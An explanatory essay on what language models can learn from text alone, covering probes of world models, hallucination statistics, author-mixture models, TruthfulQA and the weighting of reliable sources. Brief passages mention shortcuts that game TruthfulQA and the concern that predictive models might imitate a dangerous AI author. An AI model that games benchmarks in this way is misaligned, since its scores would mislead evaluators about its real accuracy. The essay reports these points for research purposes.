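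A probe can also fail because researchers train it to find information in the wrong form. The simplest probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, were wrong about more than a fifth of the squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a simple probe was enough if they trained it to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black from white. They could also control the network's moves with simple additions to its activations.

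These are early results from a network far smaller than any current chat assistant, and Othello records are unusually good evidence because they are all true and include every move. Even so, the records don't determine everything about the board. If a manufacturer printed the board in mirror image, square names included, the game records would be the same, so the network can't have learned which corner is on the player's left.

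### Places, dates and colours

Ordinary text describes the world much less completely than a record of moves describes a game. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether it still contains enough information to locate places. They ran the names of almost 40,000 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through base models from the Llama 2 family and trained simple probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places not used to train the probe, the predictions from the largest model explained 91 per cent of the variation in position. Similar probes explained 84 per cent of the variation in the death dates of historical figures and 89 per cent in the release dates of songs, films and books.

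Among schools, churches and other places within New York City, the figure was only 36 per cent. The researchers had expected this, because most of these places are obscure. People write about the location of Paris much more often than the location of a particular school in Queens.

The good result for the whole world could arise even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are from its own training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, which would be 50 per cent for random guesses. The error rose from 7 to 16 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. So the model probably represents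 some geometry itself, and the probe needs examples from each region to convert it into latitude and longitude.

There is also some evidence that the model uses this kind of information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity correlated with release dates. Fixing its activity at different levels changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. This finding is much narrower than the one for Othello. Predicting a date doesn't require a general understanding of history, and the researchers say they have not shown that these representations are part of a larger causal model of the world.

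A map recovered from text may also show a place that doesn't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the geography of Middle-earth. The map can be recovered because Tolkien's descriptions of his places are consistent with one another.

Colours are harder to describe in words than places. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. For the 18 most common names, they compared how similar the colours look with how similar the names' representations are in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The two sets of similarities were weakly correlated, at about 0.33 at most. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

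They also trained probes to predict a colour's position in a standard colour space, in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. The best model scored 0.78 after subtracting what a probe could achieve with randomly reassigned colours, but a simple count of which words appear next to each colour name scored 0.72. Even crude methods can therefore recover most of this structure from text. The structure consists of relations between colours, such as violet being nearer to purple than to olive. This is compatible with the earlier finding that text-only models often get the colours of bananas and other objects wrong, because a model can represent how colours are related without representing which objects have them.

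### Good predictions from a bad map

A model might contain a lot of accurate information without combining it coherently. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with models trained on routes through the streets of New York. When two routes end at the same junction, the same onward journeys are possible after both. A model that accepts a journey after one route but rejects it after the other is therefore treating one junction as two places.

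A model trained on random routes scored 100 per cent when tested only one turn ahead, but 50 per cent when tested on longer onward journeys. Many junctions allow the same turns, so a model can predict the next legal turn without tracking its exact location. It can therefore score very well on next-token prediction, the usual measure of a language model, even though its routes don't fit together into one street map.

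Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, using Li and colleagues' original networks. They replaced some of a network's chosen moves with other legal moves and had it continue. The network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, but the one trained on about 112,000 championship games failed at once. On ordinary championship games, its top choice had been legal about 95 per cent of the time, so the problem appeared only when play became unusual. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence about what the rules allow after a bad move. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

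In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could infer the law behind the planets' movements from the movements themselves, as Newton did. They trained a network on orbits until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately, then gave it a small amount of data about the forces on the planets and tested how it generalised. In Newton's law, the force depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, but the formula that best fit the network's answers was nonsense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that investigates why, this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

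The network had not necessarily learned anything false about orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths correctly without knowing about gravity, and a network that only has to predict paths doesn't need forces either. But a law of gravity also applies to problems that a description of paths doesn't cover, and Vafa and colleagues found that models which did better on this kind of test also learned related new tasks better. Newton worked out the law from observations of orbits and some assumptions about motion, so the difficulty here isn't that the data fit too many worlds. *From Kepler to Newton* looks for the explanation in inductive bias, the kind of pattern a network tends to learn when several would fit the data.

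Alaswad and colleagues wrote the rules of a new game in ordinary English and used it to compare text with an explicit record of the game's state. They had the rules converted into a simulator and trained programs to play in it by trial and error. These programs won about 79 per cent of their games, while leading language models working from text won 11 per cent. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the position.

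Alaswad and colleagues take this as support for models that keep an explicit state. But since the simulator came from the written rules, those rules must have contained everything needed to describe the game. The language models lacked a reliable way to apply them over many moves. The other programs had also practised the game, so the difference in scores reflects more than the benefit of an explicit state.

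### Working out what no text states

A reader can sometimes combine evidence from many texts to work out a fact that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do this. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and then trained GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The five cities' real names never appeared in the examples.

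A city known only to be 16,900 kilometres from Sydney could be anywhere on a large circle. A second distance leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third from another direction normally decides between them. Unlike the villages in the earlier example, these cities have neighbours whose positions the model has already learned, which rules out the mirror image.

After this training, the model's estimates of distances to known cities more than 2,000 kilometres away were off by 283 kilometres on average. When the researchers asked for the real names of "City 50337" and the others, without showing any of the distances, it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. It could also answer questions unrelated to distance. When it had to pick out a city's local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 per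 cent. The researchers did not let the model reason in writing before answering, so it must have put much of the evidence together during training. Giving an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt did not work.

In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of individual coin tosses. A learner needs at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The models weren't very accurate when asked directly for the coin's bias, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that answer a higher probability. The researchers could identify the coin from these probabilities for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

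These models are now old, and GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5, so current models may be much better at this. But the tasks were easier than learning from an ordinary corpus. Every example was relevant, and a fixed label such as "City 50337" marked everything about the same city. The models had also already learned geography in their earlier training, so they only had to use the distances to identify which known place had been given a new name.

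### Smells, tastes and movements

Some facts about ordinary things are so closely tied to the body that text may contain little evidence about them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people, using 18 scales. Seven scales were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting or how concrete a word is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five were about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand and arm.

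People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individuals as the standard. A model matched people on a scale if there was no evidence that it agreed with individuals less than they agreed with one another:

| Model | Training | Other scales matched (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
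| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models matched people on none of the eleven scales for senses and movement. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and closeness to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was only 26 per cent. Training on images probably helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and Gemini was trained on images but did not match people on any sensory scale.

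Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest because people write about it less, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. The first explanation fits reporting bias, since people who write about opening a door rarely mention using a hand.

A later experiment suggests that the models had more of the relevant information than their ratings showed. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini further on human ratings. They then measured how closely the model agreed with people about which words were alike. On a test set of 1,572 words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for movement improved too.

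A few thousand ratings could hardly teach a model what all these things are like from scratch. More likely, the model learned from them how to convert what it already knew into numbers on the scale. Before this training, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated slightly negatively with people's ratings, and a model that can process images is unlikely to have done so badly out of ignorance. However, training on the same kind of information as questions and answers barely improved its ratings, so the benefit depended heavily on the form of the task. The ratings used in training also gave the model new evidence from people with bodies, so the improvement is weaker support for what text alone can teach.

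Some experiences may leave even less trace in text. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, points out that most people see faces every day but find it very hard to describe one well enough for a reader to recognise it. How much a corpus contains about an experience also depends on the language. English speakers agree far less on words for smells than on words for what they see, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as what they see. A corpus of Jahai conversation might therefore teach a model more about smells than an English one of the same size.

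Trott also sees a limit to what tests on text-only models can show. A researcher has to put the question and the right answer into words, and if that is possible, a model could in principle learn the answer from other text. Such a test can show whether a model predicts what people say about smelling a flower, but anything about the smell that people can't put into words will be missing from both the test and the corpus.

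### Facts that follow from nothing else

A stranger's birthday is easy to put into words but hard for a language model to learn, because other facts in the training text are unlikely to imply it. A model that has not retained the location of Paris could work it out from distances to other cities, but it probably couldn't work out that a particular dentist in Leeds was born on 9 March. Unless somebody wrote that date down and the developers kept the text, the model can only guess.

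Kalai and co-authors (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out how often a base model should be expected to get facts such as people's birthdays wrong. Their result uses a statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. That share, 20 per cent, is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday someone writes about won't be in the corpus. The method works because if many birthdays appear only once, there must be many more that haven't appeared yet.

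For those people, a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. So a base model that always names a date should be wrong at least about 20 per cent of the time when people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as they write about them. A model may also fail to remember some of the dates that appeared once, but even one with a perfect memory would make these errors, because the single mentions measure how much it never saw.

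The result applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in text, which the training of base models encourages. It doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. A base model will do this about as often as writers do, which is rarely, because people who don't know someone's birthday seldom write about it. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and co-authors argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a model that guesses a date will score higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

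## Telling what is true from what is often written

When a model gets a stranger's birthday wrong, it is usually because its corpus doesn't contain the date. On other subjects, the corpus repeats a wrong answer thousands of times. For example, many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Most of them probably believed it, though a few may have written it only to make a child stop. Text records what its authors believed or wanted others to believe, so a model that predicts it well has to learn something about authors as well as their subject.

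### A mixture of authors

One way to write this down is to treat the text distribution as a mixture over types of author:

$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{a} P(a)\,P(\text{text} \mid a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of texts that come from authors of type $a$. Once a text has begun, its opening is evidence about who is writing, just as the word "lorry" is evidence that a writer is British. If the opening affects a later claim only through the type of author, the best prediction is

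$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{opening}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{opening})\,P(\text{claim} \mid a)$$

Suppose that two types of author write about knuckles, with these habits:

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts | 30% | 70% |
| Claim that cracking causes arthritis | 5% | 80% |
| Open with "A review of the published studies" | 20% | 1% |
| Open with "My gran always said" | 1% | 10% |

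Before reading anything, a predictor should give the false claim a probability of 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 57.5 per cent. The opening about published studies is 20 times as likely to come from a careful author, so it raises the odds that the author is careful from 3:7 to 60:7, or about 90 per cent. The probability of the false claim then falls to 13 per cent. If the predictor reads the opening about gran instead, the probability rises from 57.5 to 77 per cent.

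All three predictions are correct, because each matches how often the claim follows that opening. None of them requires knowing which authors are right.

### Language models as models of agents

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes infer parts of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions from a text, and that these inferences then affect what the models write. In his account, an author's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and that intention leads to the text. A model is given only the text, but to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to predict what else someone who believes in sentient rutabagas would believe.

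Andreas illustrates the idea with an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author and the rest only with an O-type author.

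A probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. That may be about as accurate as possible, because an O-type author who happens to begin with five A-type statements looks just like an A-type author. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, even a perfect classifier would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time because of such coincidences. Andreas could also control what the network produced. When he set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

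For real text, he relies on earlier studies. In 2017, Radford and co-authors trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single neuron predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether film reviews were favourable, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. In another study, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, and the text generated afterwards never included a suggestion to pour it out.

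Andreas says these studies cover only narrow parts of what authors believe and want. A model may also infer an intention without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages whose senders wanted something to be either recognised or evaluated. For example, someone who shares a poem may hope for congratulations rather than criticism. A probe could detect the sender's intention in all six models tested, but three of them often failed to act on it by default.

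Andreas argues that it makes little sense to ask what a base model as a whole believes about knuckles, because the people who wrote its training text disagree. Only the particular author whose text the model is continuing can be said to have a belief.

### TruthfulQA and what happened next

If base models learn to imitate authors, better ones should also be better at imitating mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write the other 380. GPT-3 gave the best result, answering 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

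The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the largest model's kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the training text. The smallest model's reply counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so small models got some credit for saying very little. But this can't fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version.

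Andreas uses TruthfulQA as evidence that models can represent an author's desire to tell the truth. When the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful Professor Smith, GPT-3's truthfulness rose from about 38 to 58 per cent, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 per cent. But Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was only 21 per cent for the best prompt. Most of the extra truthful answers with the professor prompt must have been uninformative ones, like "No comment". The prompt made the model more cautious, which is weaker evidence that it had identified an author who knew the facts.

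The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in early 2025, reported that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that even base models seemed to improve with size. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared the published scores of 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, truthfulness fell as scores on a test of common-sense reasoning rose among small models, but the two rose together among larger ones. The turning point varied from about 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and families trained on carefully selected data, such as Phi and Qwen3, showed no fall.

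The turning points for individual families are uncertain. Amin puts Pythia's at about 3.5 billion parameters, but also reports an almost perfect negative correlation between truthfulness and reasoning across all eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion. If truthfulness recovered much in the larger models, the correlation would be weaker.

The test also has weaknesses. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The creators replaced it with a version that has two answers per question, but *Judging by the Cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and number of negations, can still be used to pick the true answer 68.9 per cent of the time. Models scored similarly on the two versions, so they probably weren't relying much on the tricks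 that the new version removed.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model could do better than repeat the most common answer if it learned that some sources are more reliable than others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, that let a model treat them as a group. A medical journal and an astronomy textbook cover different facts, but a model that groups them can predict that both would be right about a subject even if it has seen only one of them cover it.

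One experiment tested this with invented arithmetic. Each of four operators had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and each equation in the training text was labelled with its author. Some authors appeared with only three of the operators. When the other authors were each either mostly right about everything or mostly wrong about everything, the network predicted that an author who was reliable on three operators would be reliable on the fourth. When the other authors were each right about different operators, it predicted that the same author would get the fourth one wrong. Both sets of training text contained the true meaning of every operator, but only the first contained a pattern linking the truth about one operator to the truth about another.

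Developers can make sources easier to identify by labelling them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on average as one trained normally on 50 per cent more text. Putting the address of Factmonster, a trivia site, before common-sense questions gave a score of 60.9 per cent, while the address of the message board 4chan gave 53.6 per cent. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, which suggests labels help mainly by showing which pages come from the same place.

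Labels can also give a model less practice at working out a text's source. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer.

A source's past accuracy can affect how much a model later learns from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included definitions of the aliases, each marked with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model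 on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but on no questions about them. The model later answered questions about these new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag.

The effect was small, though it grew with model size. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. "Reliable" here means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text.

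Explicit warnings that a text is false seem to work less well than one might expect. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that further training on documents that flag a claim as false makes models treat the claim as true. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, describes the same effect for documents labelled as fiction. In informal experiments described in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a plain statement that the document was false had little effect, but naming a known fiction writer as its author, or quoting a credible expert who rejected it, helped significantly. This fits the idea that models learn from the kinds of clues in ordinary text, since novels have authors' names on them but rarely begin with a statement that they are false.

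Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example. In a discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers described early tests in which models repeated a retracted paper's findings, yet said it had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. But the training text may also have included copies without the retraction notice.

Models can have similar trouble with sources they are given to read. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, fan fiction and anonymous rants. All the models could identify which kinds of source were more trustworthy. But when the only relevant document was unreliable, every model repeated its claims more than 35 per cent of the time, despite instructions to ignore such sources. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and those that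 reasoned before answering did best. All the models tested are now old.

### When errors agree with one another

A model with no information about sources might still give the right answer the highest probability, because errors tend to differ from one another. Suppose half the texts about a sum give the right answer, 12, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model that only copies these frequencies gives 12 a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent, so its most likely answer is right.

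Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training produces a preference that the frequencies in the training text don't explain. He trained networks on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors that could have appeared. A network that only copied the frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50 per cent of the combined probability.

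When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59 per cent share. The usual method, which compares the correct solution only with the one error in the training text, would have exaggerated this to 78 per cent. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, the correct solution's share was 49 per cent, so the network showed no preference for the truth. Larger networks, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. When the false rule was also more common, the network preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of cases with three false solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90 per cent with four for every one.

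Krestnikov found one exception, a false rule that affected only the first step of a calculation and did slightly worse than the true rule. An earlier version of the paper attributed the results to truth being easier to compress than error, but he withdrew that explanation after two experiments designed to support it did not.

The belief about broken mirrors resembles the consistent false rule because nearly everyone who repeats it says the bad luck lasts seven years, whereas people who misremember a date give many different wrong dates. However, real falsehoods are often easier to detect than Krestnikov's because a corpus may contain other facts that conflict with them. For example, a claim about arthritis can be checked against what doctors write about patients' hands.

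### Asking for the truth and asking for the next words

On a page about superstitions, a base model should complete a sentence about smashing a mirror with "seven years of bad luck" because those words are the most likely to come next. The claim is false, so a test of truthfulness counts it as a mistake.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats a language model as predicting what a source of data, such as the web, would show. On this view, a prompt is a condition, and the model predicts how a page that begins with the prompt would continue. To get a good answer to a medical question, a user should therefore write the beginning of a page on which a good answer is likely to follow.

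This method becomes less reliable as users ask for more because, as the paper points out, asking for something better means conditioning on something less likely. Many pages contain a competent doctor's advice on arthritis, so a prompt can easily suggest such a page. If a page instead begins "This article, published in 2090, describes the complete cure", the most likely author is a novelist or a fraud, and an accurate prediction would be fiction. The paper also raises the concern that the most likely author of a text beyond human ability might be a dangerous AI system, whose writing the model would then predict.

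In post-training, developers can reward a model for being right, whether or not its answer is a likely continuation. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* notes that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. Some of this training may simply change which known answer a model gives. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, probes could find both the true and the false answer in the network's activations, whichever type of author the network was imitating.

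They also trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Human judges found that its truthfulness on the other questions, which concerned unrelated facts, rose from 32 to 58 per cent. Training on a fifth of the questions gave most of the benefit, so the model was probably not learning the facts from them. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, which could be chance. Part of the larger gain may have come from learning patterns in the test, where the right answer is often "no".

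Raters who share a misconception will reward it, as readers of Nora's magazine would reward "Almaty", but whether a program runs doesn't depend on how many people have written that it should.

### When every author is wrong

In the example about knuckles, a prompt could lower the probability of the false claim because some authors knew better. Suppose instead that careful and careless authors both make a false claim 99 per cent of the time. The prediction is then

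$$P(a_1 \mid \text{opening}) \times 0.99 + P(a_2 \mid \text{opening}) \times 0.99 = 0.99$$

whatever the opening is, because the two probabilities of authors always add up to one. Labelling the sources wouldn't help either, since the most reliable source makes the same mistake.

Nineteenth-century physics comes close to this case. Almost every physicist believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and a model trained only on their writing should produce the same claim whether it is writing as a professor or a schoolboy. Luo and colleagues' model, trained on text up to 1913, shows a related limit. They measured how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its predictions were worse for events after 1913, while a modern model's predictions changed little over time.

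Authors who share an error may still record evidence against it. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published an experiment that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. A clever enough reader of the physics journals might have begun to doubt that the ether existed, even if none of the authors did. Text lacks the evidence to settle such a question only if people would have written the same things whether or not they were wrong. But a base model that had concluded there was no ether would still have to write about it as its authors did to predict its corpus well.

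Later training can instead reward the conclusion a model reaches. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900 and then rewarded for explaining why the physics of that time fails to account for observations such as radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test. The developer chose those observations knowing how physics had turned out, so the result doesn't show that the old text alone would have been enough.

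When nobody has recorded evidence about a claim, someone has to collect it. Donald Unger, a doctor in California, cracked the knuckles of his left hand at least twice a day for 50 years and left his right hand alone. In 1998 he reported that neither hand had arthritis, despite the common warning that cracking knuckles causes it. One pair of hands is a small sample, but his report added evidence, which repeating the warning does not.
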